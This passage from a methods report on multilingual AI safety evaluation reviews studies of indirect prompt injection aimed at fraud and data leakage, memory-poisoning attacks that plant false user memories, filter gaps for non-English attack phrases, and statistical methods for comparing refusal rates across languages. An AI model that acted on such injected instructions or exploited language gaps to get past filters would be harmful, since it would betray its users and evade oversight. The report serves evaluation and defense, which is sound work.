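
Translating the system instructions may weaken a rule against obeying text found on web pages, and translating the injected instruction may make it harder for the model to follow. Leaving the injected instruction in English on a Swahili page makes it stand out, which could expose the attack or just draw the model's attention to it. An evaluator who translates everything at once can't separate these effects.

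Four studies cover a few of the combinations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) translated all four parts but left many of the tool names in English. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) translated all four parts into Bangla. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan G, 2026) compared whole prompts in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) changed only the language of the outside material.

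None of them tests a user who writes in Swahili about an English web page containing an English injection, which is probably a common situation in Kenya. They also don't test an attack that hides a Swahili instruction in an English page.

### The institutes' test of AI agents

After their ten-language test, which included some injection prompts, the government AI institutes tested agents in English and eight other languages. Seah and colleagues report results for two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, using simulated tools. Of these tasks, 38 contained a hidden injection, with 13 aimed at fraud and 25 at leaking private information. The agent passed if it ignored or refused the injection, and failed if it carried out any of the harm or refused the user's harmless task.

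The Australian team compared English with Mandarin Chinese.

| Model and type of injection | English: passed (%) | Chinese: passed (%) | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, fraud | 31 | 8 | 4 and 1 of 13 |
| Model A, leakage | 84 | 56 | 21 and 14 of 25 |
| Model B, fraud | 23 | 8 | 3 and 1 of 13 |
| Model B, leakage | 4 | 20 | 1 and 5 of 25 |

Model A did worse in Chinese on both types, while Model B did better on leakage. Model B's improvement was four tasks, and a difference that large would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

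The institutes divided passes by all the tasks, including those that annotators couldn't assess because of a technical failure. Model B's 4 percent pass rate in English therefore doesn't mean that 96 percent of the attacks worked. The Australian team reports that Model B often stopped with an error, so a change in the number of errors could shift its pass rate even if its resistance stayed the same.

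Technical failures can also raise the pass rate. The team found that agents working in Chinese sometimes missed tool calls they had made in English, or took a different route through the task. An agent that never opens the file containing the injection can't follow it, so an annotator may record a pass because the attack failed. Some annotators were also more willing than others to mark such cases as impossible to assess.

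The next table gives pass rates on all 38 injection tasks for each language that has figures for both models. The English row uses the Japanese team's figures.

| Language | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | 8 |
| Swahili | 79 | 32 |
| Hindi | 61 | 11 |
| Japanese | 58 | 13 |
| Telugu | 53 | 5 |
| Chinese | 39 | 16 |

Model B, the weaker agent, had a higher pass rate in four of the five other languages than in English. The Canadian team saw the same thing in Farsi and attributed it to the models' lower ability in the language, because many more tool calls failed. Agents that started on something harmful often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. That is plausible, but the unfinished attacks can't explain the higher pass rate, because the institutes counted partial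 harm as a failure.

The annotations are too inconsistent to support a ranking of the languages. Each model ran once in English, yet on the 25 harmless tasks without an injection, the Japanese team gives Model B an English pass rate of 28 percent and the Australian team gives it 12 percent. The gap is four tasks, the same size as Model B's whole advantage in Chinese on leakage. Automated grading was even less reliable in places. According to the Japanese team, one judge model passed Model A on 28 percent of the leakage injections in both English and Japanese, while human annotators passed it on 84 percent in English and 76 percent in Japanese.

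### Counting only agents that finish the task

Muhtadi and Tazwar tested seven open models on emails, tables, code and other material containing injected instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 31.1 percent of the time in English and 26.0 percent in Bangla. They also measured how often a model completed harmless tasks, and how often it both resisted an attack and completed the task. The last two columns of the table below combine the results for both languages.

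| Model | Attack success, English (%) | Attack success, Bangla (%) | Completed harmless tasks (%) | Resisted and completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 18.7 | 23.0 | 11.7 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 20.7 | 68.2 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.7 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.1 | 45.0 | 66.4 | 19 |

BLOOMZ had the lowest attack success rate in English of the seven models, but it could barely do the tasks. About 71 percent of attacks across the seven models failed, but the models both resisted the attack and completed the task only 16 percent of the time. Without separate completion rates for each language, it's unclear whether the lower average attack success rate in Bangla reflects better resistance or a poorer understanding of Bangla. The attacks were machine-translated, which may also have weakened them.

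A drop in attack success can also be misleading when it comes from a defense, because the model may complete fewer tasks. Muhtadi and Tazwar added a detector that warned the model about suspicious material. For Qwen3.5 9B, attack success fell from 41.1 to 10.7 percent in English and from 45.0 to 32.7 percent in Bangla. But the share of attacked runs in which the model both resisted the attack and completed the task fell from 19 to 2 percent.

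*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with access to a computer's command line. The benchmark varies the task, the attack and the attack's location, but not the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2 percent, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, but 26.3 percent of the attacks succeeded, so in at least a fifth of these runs it did what both the user and the attacker wanted.

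So an agent should count as resisting only if it encountered the injected instruction, did not act on it, and completed the user's task. An evaluator can then divide the rate of resistance by the rate at which the agent completes the same tasks without an attack, as Moon and colleagues did for conflicting instructions. INFUSE includes runs without an attack for nearly all its models. The counts below are invented.

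| Outcome | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: followed the injection | 20 | 12 |
| Attacked: ignored it and completed the task | 72 | 40 |
| Attacked: ignored it and failed the task | 8 | 48 |
| Not attacked: completed the task | 90 | 50 |

Each language has 100 runs with an attack and 100 without. Dividing the second row by the fourth gives 0.80 in both languages (72/90 in English and 40/50 in Swahili). By this measure, the agent is equally resistant in both languages and only less capable in Swahili, although it looks safer in Swahili when judged by attack success alone.

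### A comprehension check for injected instructions

An agent that can do its task in Tamil may still misread an injected instruction. Madhusudhanan G checked for this in a small study of the Indian model Sarvam-105B. The study used eight scenarios, each in English, Tamil and Tanglish, under four conditions. One condition had no attack. In another, the target instruction came from a trusted source, so the model was supposed to follow it. The other two hid the instruction in untrusted material, one with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned on and the other with it off.

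When there was no attack, the model completed all 23 tasks that returned a response. It also followed 23 of the 24 trusted instructions. It must therefore have followed at least seven of the eight in Tamil, so it is unlikely to have ignored the injected instructions because it couldn't understand the language. An attack counted as successful only if the reply exactly matched the attacker's target, and as resisted only if the reply exactly matched the correct answer to the task. All other replies went into a third category, so nonsense did not count as safe.

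The attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan G says these numbers don't support a comparison between the languages. The 16 attempts were eight scenarios tested twice, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, a difference this large between English and Tamil would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time.

The study's results show that so few scenarios can mislead. Turning on reasoning seemed to cut successful attacks from 5 of 12 to 1 of 11 in the first four scenarios, but in four new ones they rose from 2 of 12 to 3 of 12. A language gap based on eight scenarios could reverse just as easily with different scenarios.

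### English injections in foreign-language documents

Pulipaka and colleagues studied assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. In their attack, an instruction hidden in a document is meant to make the assistant save a false memory, which could influence it long after the document is gone. The English test had 500 false memories about the user, such as their preferences and beliefs, and 200 about how an agent should act. The multilingual test used ten documents in each of 20 languages and kept the injected text in English. The table shows how often the main attack planted a false memory when the model controlled its own memory and had no added defense.

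| Model | English, preferences and beliefs (%) | English, agent actions (%) | Other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95.5 |

Surrounding the attack with a foreign language gave the models little or no protection. The multilingual rates are close to those in the first column for every model except Kimi, which suggests that the multilingual test mostly used the kind of memories in that column. The mix of memories matters a great deal for Claude. If half had been about agent actions, we would expect Claude's rate to be about 35 percent even if language had no effect.

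The documents also differed, since 188 of the 200 multilingual ones were BBC articles, whereas the English ones included computer code, patents and legal filings. So even Kimi's drop of 7.5 points can't be attributed to language. With a simpler attack, Kimi's rate rose instead, from 62.8 percent on the English preferences and beliefs to 73.5 percent in the other languages.

With only ten documents per language, the average could easily hide a problem in one language. If the attack had failed on every Igbo document, the overall rate would have fallen by at most 5 points. The study's language groups can't replace separate results for each language, because they class Korean as low-resource and Swahili as mid- or high-resource, the reverse of their order in MultiJail.

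Rates near 100 percent also can't rise much in another language. Larger differences appeared once the researchers added defenses and adapted the attack to them. With one combination of defenses, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 26.4 percent of the time for English preferences and beliefs and 49.5 percent of the time in the other languages. With a different defense, the rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 15.2 percent in English to 4.5 percent in the other languages. Both differences are too large to be chance, but either could come from the change of documents rather than the change of language.

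Sometimes a gap between languages clearly comes from outside the model. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that 25.1 percent of English injections and 73.5 percent of Brazilian Portuguese ones got past the defenses. One layer of those defenses looked for known attack phrases but had no rule for 34 percent of the Portuguese patterns. Adding rules could narrow the gap without changing the model, so an evaluator should test the model with and without its filters.

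### How low success rates hide differences

Attacks on the more resistant models rarely succeed, which makes it hard to compare languages. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

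Suppose translation doubled the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.5 to 1 percent. With 38 attempts per language, the number of injection tasks in the institutes' test, the most likely result would be no successes in either language. With 1,000 attempts, we would expect 5 successes in one language and 10 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 6,000, we would expect 30 and 60, a clear difference if the attempts were independent. The attempts in the competition were not independent, because participants reused attacks that worked.

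Starting with attacks that have already succeeded gives higher success rates. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though only 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But translating these attacks could weaken them, as may have happened with MultiJail's prompts. A lower success rate after translation might therefore not mean that the model is more resistant in the new language, because an attacker who wrote in that language from the start might succeed as often as one writing in the original language.

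## How to design an evaluation that detects representation-dependent safety behavior

An evaluator can avoid most of the problems described so far by making a few decisions before running the test. Official guidance covers only some of these decisions. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and check automated grading against human judgments. But refusal testing is outside the document's scope.

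### State the claim

"The model is as safe in Swahili as in English" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, at the model's default settings and on the first attempt, its refusal rate for harmful requests in Swahili is within 10 percentage points of its rate in English.

A claim about an unsafe-response rate should state the number of attempts per prompt, because that number changes what the rate measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. They criticize a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. For the first method, the researchers picked the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt. For the second, they used a single reply. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of getting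 a harmful reply, 392 attempts will produce at least one 98 percent of the time, so the two figures are weak evidence about which attack is better.

The same mistake can create a gap between languages. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts in English and always refuses the other 80, while in Swahili it has a 20 percent chance of answering each prompt on any attempt. With one attempt per prompt, the unsafe-response rate is 20 percent in both languages. With ten attempts, the share of prompts that get at least one unsafe answer is still 20 percent in English but about 89 percent in Swahili, so the model is far less safe in Swahili against someone who keeps trying. An evaluator could report either comparison, but should not compare one attempt in English with ten in Swahili.

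### Choose representations and write matched prompts

If the claim is about users in Kenya, the test should include Swahili, English and the mixture of the two that many people type. A test about attackers should include ciphers, provided the model can decode them. Attackers can pick whichever representation works best, so the highest unsafe-response rate across representations matters more than the average. The evaluator should choose the representations before testing, because the highest rate among twenty will usually exceed the highest among three, even if only by chance.

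If a test mixes Spanish and English, the evaluator should record the language of each part of the request and of the system prompt, because which part is in which language can change the refusal rate. Zhou and colleagues divided harmful requests into the instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, then translated only one of the two. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate was 13.7 percentage points higher when the instruction was in Spanish and the harmful content in English than the other way around. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was only 0.5 points.

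Each prompt should make the same request in every representation, and that request should be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. A high unsafe-response rate on such prompts may just mean the model answers ordinary questions.

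Writing a second English version of each prompt also helps. If rewording a prompt in English changes the outcome as often as translating it does, the language itself may have little effect.

### Add harmless counterparts and comprehension checks

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. After seeing the results, Dahir added 50 harmless Somali prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

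| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful | Harmless Somali: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 | 0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 | 4 |

Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 percentage points, but it complied with only 12 percent of the harmful Somali requests. It probably could not answer usefully in Somali, since it gave a helpful answer to only 2 percent of the harmless prompts. Aya complied with 17 percent of the harmful requests in English and a smaller share in Somali. Without the harmless prompts and the "unclear" label, a reader could mistake the falling refusal rates for a large rise in harmful answers.

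Aya also seems to refuse 34 percent of harmless Somali requests but only 5 percent of harmful ones. The grading may explain the difference, because a model judge labeled most of the replies to harmful prompts and could count a vague deflection as unclear, while a person labeled the replies to harmless ones. An evaluator should use the same judge and the same labels for both sets of replies.

An evaluation needs harmless prompts in every representation, because how often a model refuses them can vary widely. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), an OLMo model refused 47.9 percent of harmless prompts in Czech and 6.5 percent in Amharic. The best harmless prompts match the harmful ones in length, subject and structure.

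To check comprehension, the evaluator can ask the model in a separate conversation to restate the request, then score whether it recovered the harmful part. Zhou and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recovered both the instruction and the content in 70.4 percent of prompts. Across all prompts, Gemini refused 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated than when the harmful content was, in both Spanish and Chinese. Among prompts it understood in both versions, the gap was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues treat these last two figures as a secondary check because the prompts a model understands may not be typical. An evaluator should therefore report the gap for all prompts and for only those the model understood.

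### Verify the meaning

Native speakers should compare every translation with the original before anyone runs the test, so that the models' replies cannot influence their judgment. They should judge whether the two versions mean the same thing and are equally harmful. For a cipher, a program can decode each prompt and compare it with the original letter by letter.

Using a model for this check can distort the test. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 harmful prompts, and automatic screening left 190. It removed all 45 copyright prompts and 17 of the 20 on chemical and biological harm. The checking model marked 24 English copyright prompts as having lost their original intent, although nobody had changed them. It gave no result for many of the chemical and biological prompts.

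If a prompt fails the check in one language, the evaluator should drop it from every language so that all are tested on the same prompts. The report should give the number of prompts in each subject before and after these removals, because a test that has lost its most dangerous prompts supports a narrower claim.

### Choose the number of prompts and replies

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts from the uncertainty that comes from random variation in the replies:

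variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts and K the number of replies to each. Increasing K reduces only the second term, while increasing n reduces both.

Suppose an evaluator collects ten replies to each of 30 prompts and finds that the model refused 80 percent of the time. Treating these as 300 independent results gives a standard error of 2.3 points. But if the model always refuses 24 of the prompts and never refuses the other six, the extra replies add no information, and the standard error is 7.3 points. The evaluator should average the replies to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 30 averages. Results from translations of the same prompt aren't independent either. On a mathematics test with each question in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error of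 the overall score 1.88 times as large.

In one of Miller's examples, with 198 prompts, sampling ten replies per prompt instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited replies would lower it only to 6.6 points. A few replies per prompt are usually enough to estimate an average, and further effort is better spent on new prompts. More replies are needed to identify the individual prompts on which the model's behavior changed.

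Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. A model that refuses a prompt nine times in ten at its usual temperature might refuse it every time at zero, which would hide the failures that users encounter.

The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the gap and on how many prompts change outcome. If 15 percent change in one direction or the other, with one reply to each, detecting the gap 80 percent of the time takes about 110 prompts for a 10-point gap, 460 for a 5-point gap and 1,300 for a 3-point gap.

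Running the English test twice shows how much results change when the representation stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for 40 versions and settings of two open models. On questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan also tested refusal with 35 harmful questions and calculated that the smallest shift such a test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

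### Validate the judge in each representation

A judge can be equally accurate in two languages and still report different unsafe-response rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true unsafe-response rate of 50 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet it reports 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. These figures imply that it catches 76 percent of the first system's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of its safe ones, while for the second it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the judge misses unsafe replies and how often it flags safe ones in each language, not just its overall accuracy.

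Judges often make different errors in different languages, so we can't assume that a judge's biases cancel out when we compare its ratings across languages. Kaplan argues that they cancel out when a judge rates a model before and after fine-tuning, but that argument requires the biases to stay the same.

Native speakers should label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The sample needs enough harmful replies to show how often the judge misses them. Dahir found perfect agreement on 74 replies, but only six of them were harmful. A judge that misses nearly 40 percent of harmful replies could plausibly get all six right. With enough labels, the evaluator can correct the reported rates using the method described for the ten-language test.

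An automatic judge may not label every reply. Dahir's judge declined to classify 34 of 800 replies, apparently because of its own safety training, so a person had to label them. In *AfriGuard* (2026), two automatic evaluators gave different refusal rates for the same African-language replies, perhaps partly because one could process longer texts without truncating them. The evaluation also needs a rule for empty replies. Zhou and colleagues' main results grew by 1.0 and 1.5 points when they counted ten empty replies as failures to refuse instead of as missing data.

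### Fix the analysis in advance

The evaluator should write down the main comparisons, the statistical tests and the treatment of missing replies before seeing the results, because these choices can affect whether a difference counts as statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues chose six main tests in advance. Three of the differences were about 5.3 points, and after correction for six tests, each had a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

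They used the exact version of McNemar's test, which compares the number of prompts that changed in each direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this version too cautious and recommend a modified version, the mid-p test. With that test and the same correction, all three differences would have been significant, with p-values of about 0.04. The mid-p test is the better choice, but choosing it after seeing the results would let evaluators pick the conclusion they prefer.

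### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 harmful prompts, each in English and in a second language, and collects one reply to each version.

| | Second language: refused | Second language: not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English: refused | 320 | 40 |
| English: not refused | 20 | 20 |

The model refused 90 percent of the prompts in English and 85 percent in the second language, a gap of 5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 60 prompts whose outcome changed:

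(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

The p-value is about 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The mid-p test gives almost the same value here.

The next step is to estimate how large the gap could be. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* gives the variance of a paired difference, which depends on the shares of prompts that changed in each direction (10 and 5 percent):

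standard error = √[(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 400] = 0.0192

The 90 percent interval is 5 ± 1.645 × 1.92 points, or about 1.8 to 8.2 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.33 points instead of 1.92, so matching the prompts makes the estimate more precise without requiring more replies.

### Test for equivalence

The whole interval lies within the claim's 10-point margin, so the evaluator can conclude that the gap is real and smaller than 10 points. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains this method, called equivalence testing. It tests whether the true difference could be above the upper margin or below the lower one. If the data rule out both at the 5 percent level, the two conditions count as equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90 percent interval fits inside the margin gives the same answer.

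A non-significant difference does not show equivalence. Suppose the evaluator had used only 40 prompts, with four refused only in English and two refused only in the second language. The gap is still 5 points, but McNemar's statistic falls to 0.67, with a p-value of about 0.41. The 90 percent interval runs from −5 to 15 points. The test is too small to rule out a 15-point loss of refusal, and a report of "no difference" would miss that possibility.

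The conclusion also depends on the margin, and 10 points is hard to justify in this example. The share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse rises from 10 to 15 percent, a 50 percent increase in failures. For a model that fails on 2 percent of English prompts, a 10-point margin would allow a failure rate of nearly 12 percent in the second language. With a 5-point margin, the worked example would fail the equivalence test. The evaluator should choose the margin before the test, based on how many extra failures would change the decision to release the model. If only a loss of safety matters, the evaluator only needs to check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

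Even a well-chosen margin covers only the average, not changes on individual prompts. In the example, 60 of the 400 prompts changed outcome. If two English runs differ on 30 prompts, randomness alone would explain about half of those 60 changes.

### Check whether the drop is specific to harm

The model might simply refuse less of everything in the second language. To find out, the evaluator also runs 400 harmless counterparts.

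| | Second language: refused | Second language: not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English: refused | 8 | 12 |
| English: not refused | 8 | 372 |

Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 1 point, from 5 to 4 percent. Subtracting this from the 5-point drop on harmful prompts leaves 4 points that seem specific to harm. If changes on the two sets of prompts are unrelated, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.92² + 1.12²), or 2.22 points. The 95 percent interval is about −0.4 to 8.4 points. The evaluator has good evidence that refusals of harmful prompts fell, but not quite enough to say that they fell more than refusals of harmless ones.

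The evidence is even weaker on the logit scale, where the refusal rate fell by 0.46 on harmful prompts and 0.23 on harmless ones. Only half of the drop on harmful prompts therefore looks specific to harm. The evaluator should choose the scale in advance and preferably report results on both.

An evaluator would need about 970 harmful and 970 harmless prompts to detect a harm-specific drop of 4 points 80 percent of the time. Many studies have far fewer harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues had 50, and their estimates on those prompts ranged from −8 to +6 points, none of them significant, so they could not tell whether their main results were specific to harm. If each harmful prompt has its own harmless counterpart, the evaluator can calculate the difference within each pair, which accounts for any correlation between the two.

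The evaluation also needs to check whether the replies to harmless prompts are useful. A low refusal rate means little if the model hardly ever gives a helpful answer, as with Llama in Somali.

### Interpret very low rates

A model that gives no unsafe answers in 300 independent trials could still have a true unsafe-answer rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, it would pass all 300 trials about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper confidence limit after n trials without an unsafe answer is 3/n. At a 1 percent rate, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 100 unsafe answers.

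Two languages with no failures in 300 trials each could still have true failure rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, a tenfold difference. The two languages would easily pass an equivalence test with a 10-percentage-point margin, so at low rates the margin should be much smaller or expressed as a ratio. The trials also have to be independent, so ten replies to each of 30 prompts do not count as 300 trials for a claim about harmful requests in general.

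An evaluation can detect a difference even when failures are rare, if they are concentrated in a few languages or formats. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models refused ordinary medical questions, with 400 answers in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused in about 16 of 3,600 answers (0.44 percent), but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu.

### Correct for testing many prompts

Testing each of 400 prompts for a change between languages at the 5 percent level would produce about 20 false positives if nothing had changed, so it is common to correct for multiple comparisons.

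Holm's method limits the chance of even one false flag. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, flagging each result until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of flags that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags the results with the k smallest p-values.

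Suppose five prompts have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.035 and 0.30. Holm's method flags only the first, because 0.018 is above 0.05/4. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, because 0.035 is below 0.05 × 4/5. Holm's method suits the main claims in a report, where one false result could mislead readers. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing which prompts native speakers should recheck, since a few false flags only add some reading.

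Testing each prompt separately requires many replies per prompt. With 400 prompts, Holm's first threshold is 0.000125. If the model refuses a prompt all ten times in English, the difference passes that threshold only if the model refuses at most once in ten tries in Swahili. A difference that passes is not necessarily differential item functioning (DIF), because it includes the overall effect of the language.

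### Match the analysis to the data

| Models tested | Analysis | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| One | McNemar's test and an equivalence test | Whether refusal changes, and by how much |
| A few | Mixed model | Whether the change differs between models, and how much it varies between prompts |
| Dozens | Item response theory (IRT) with DIF detection | Which prompts change after matching models on safety |

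A mixed model is a regression that also estimates how much prompts differ from one another. For two language models tested in English and Swahili, it could be

log-odds of refusal = β0 + β1G + β2M + β3(G × M) + u + wG

G is 0 for English and 1 for Swahili, and M is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. β1 is the first model's shift in refusal from English to Swahili, and β3 is the second model's shift minus the first's. Each prompt has its own u, which makes refusal more or less likely in both languages, and its own w, which is its extra shift in Swahili. If the values of w vary widely, the language affects some prompts much more than others.

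*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used mixed models with a term like u but none like w. Leaving out w can be reasonable for other questions, but in a comparison of languages it means assuming that every prompt shifts by the same amount in logits. If the shifts vary, the margin of error on β1 will usually be too small.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models for benchmark results more generally. NIST, the US standards agency, summarizes the work in *New Report*, which describes an analysis of 22 leading models and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second have a wider margin of error because they also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. A claim about harmful requests in Swahili needs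 this wider margin unless the evaluator limits the claim to the prompts tested.

With dozens of language models, the evaluator can fit an item response theory (IRT) model and look for differential item functioning (DIF), provided suitable anchor items exist and one trait is enough to describe refusal. The 16 language models in the MultiJail analysis are probably near the minimum for this approach.

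Evaluators can run the simpler statistical tests with the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which handles matched prompts, repeated replies and corrections for multiple tests.

### What a report should disclose

Other researchers can check an analysis only if they have the result for each prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results. For a safety test, the evaluator can release the labels for each prompt and withhold the harmful text.

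Settings such as step-by-step reasoning also need to be the same in every language, cipher and format tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The two gave aligned answers to questions about self-interest about equally often when step-by-step reasoning was on, but the rate for the model trained on mostly harmful advice was 30 percentage points lower when reasoning was off. If a model reasoned in one language and not in another, a comparison of the two couldn't show whether language or reasoning caused a difference in safety.

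A report should therefore include:

- the claim, with the number of attempts, the equivalence margin and the reason for choosing it
- the model version, test dates, system prompt and its language, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting
- who wrote, translated and checked the prompts, and how many they dropped from each subject
- counts of refused, unsafe, unclear and empty replies in each representation
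- results on harmless prompts and comprehension checks in each representation
- the number of separate prompts, the number of replies to each, and how many outcomes changed when the English test was repeated
- the two-by-two table behind each comparison, with the gap and its interval
- the judge's error rates in each representation, and how many human labels they come from
- every planned test, the correction for multiple tests, and any analysis added after seeing the results
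- a label for every reply, with a prompt number that stays the same across representations
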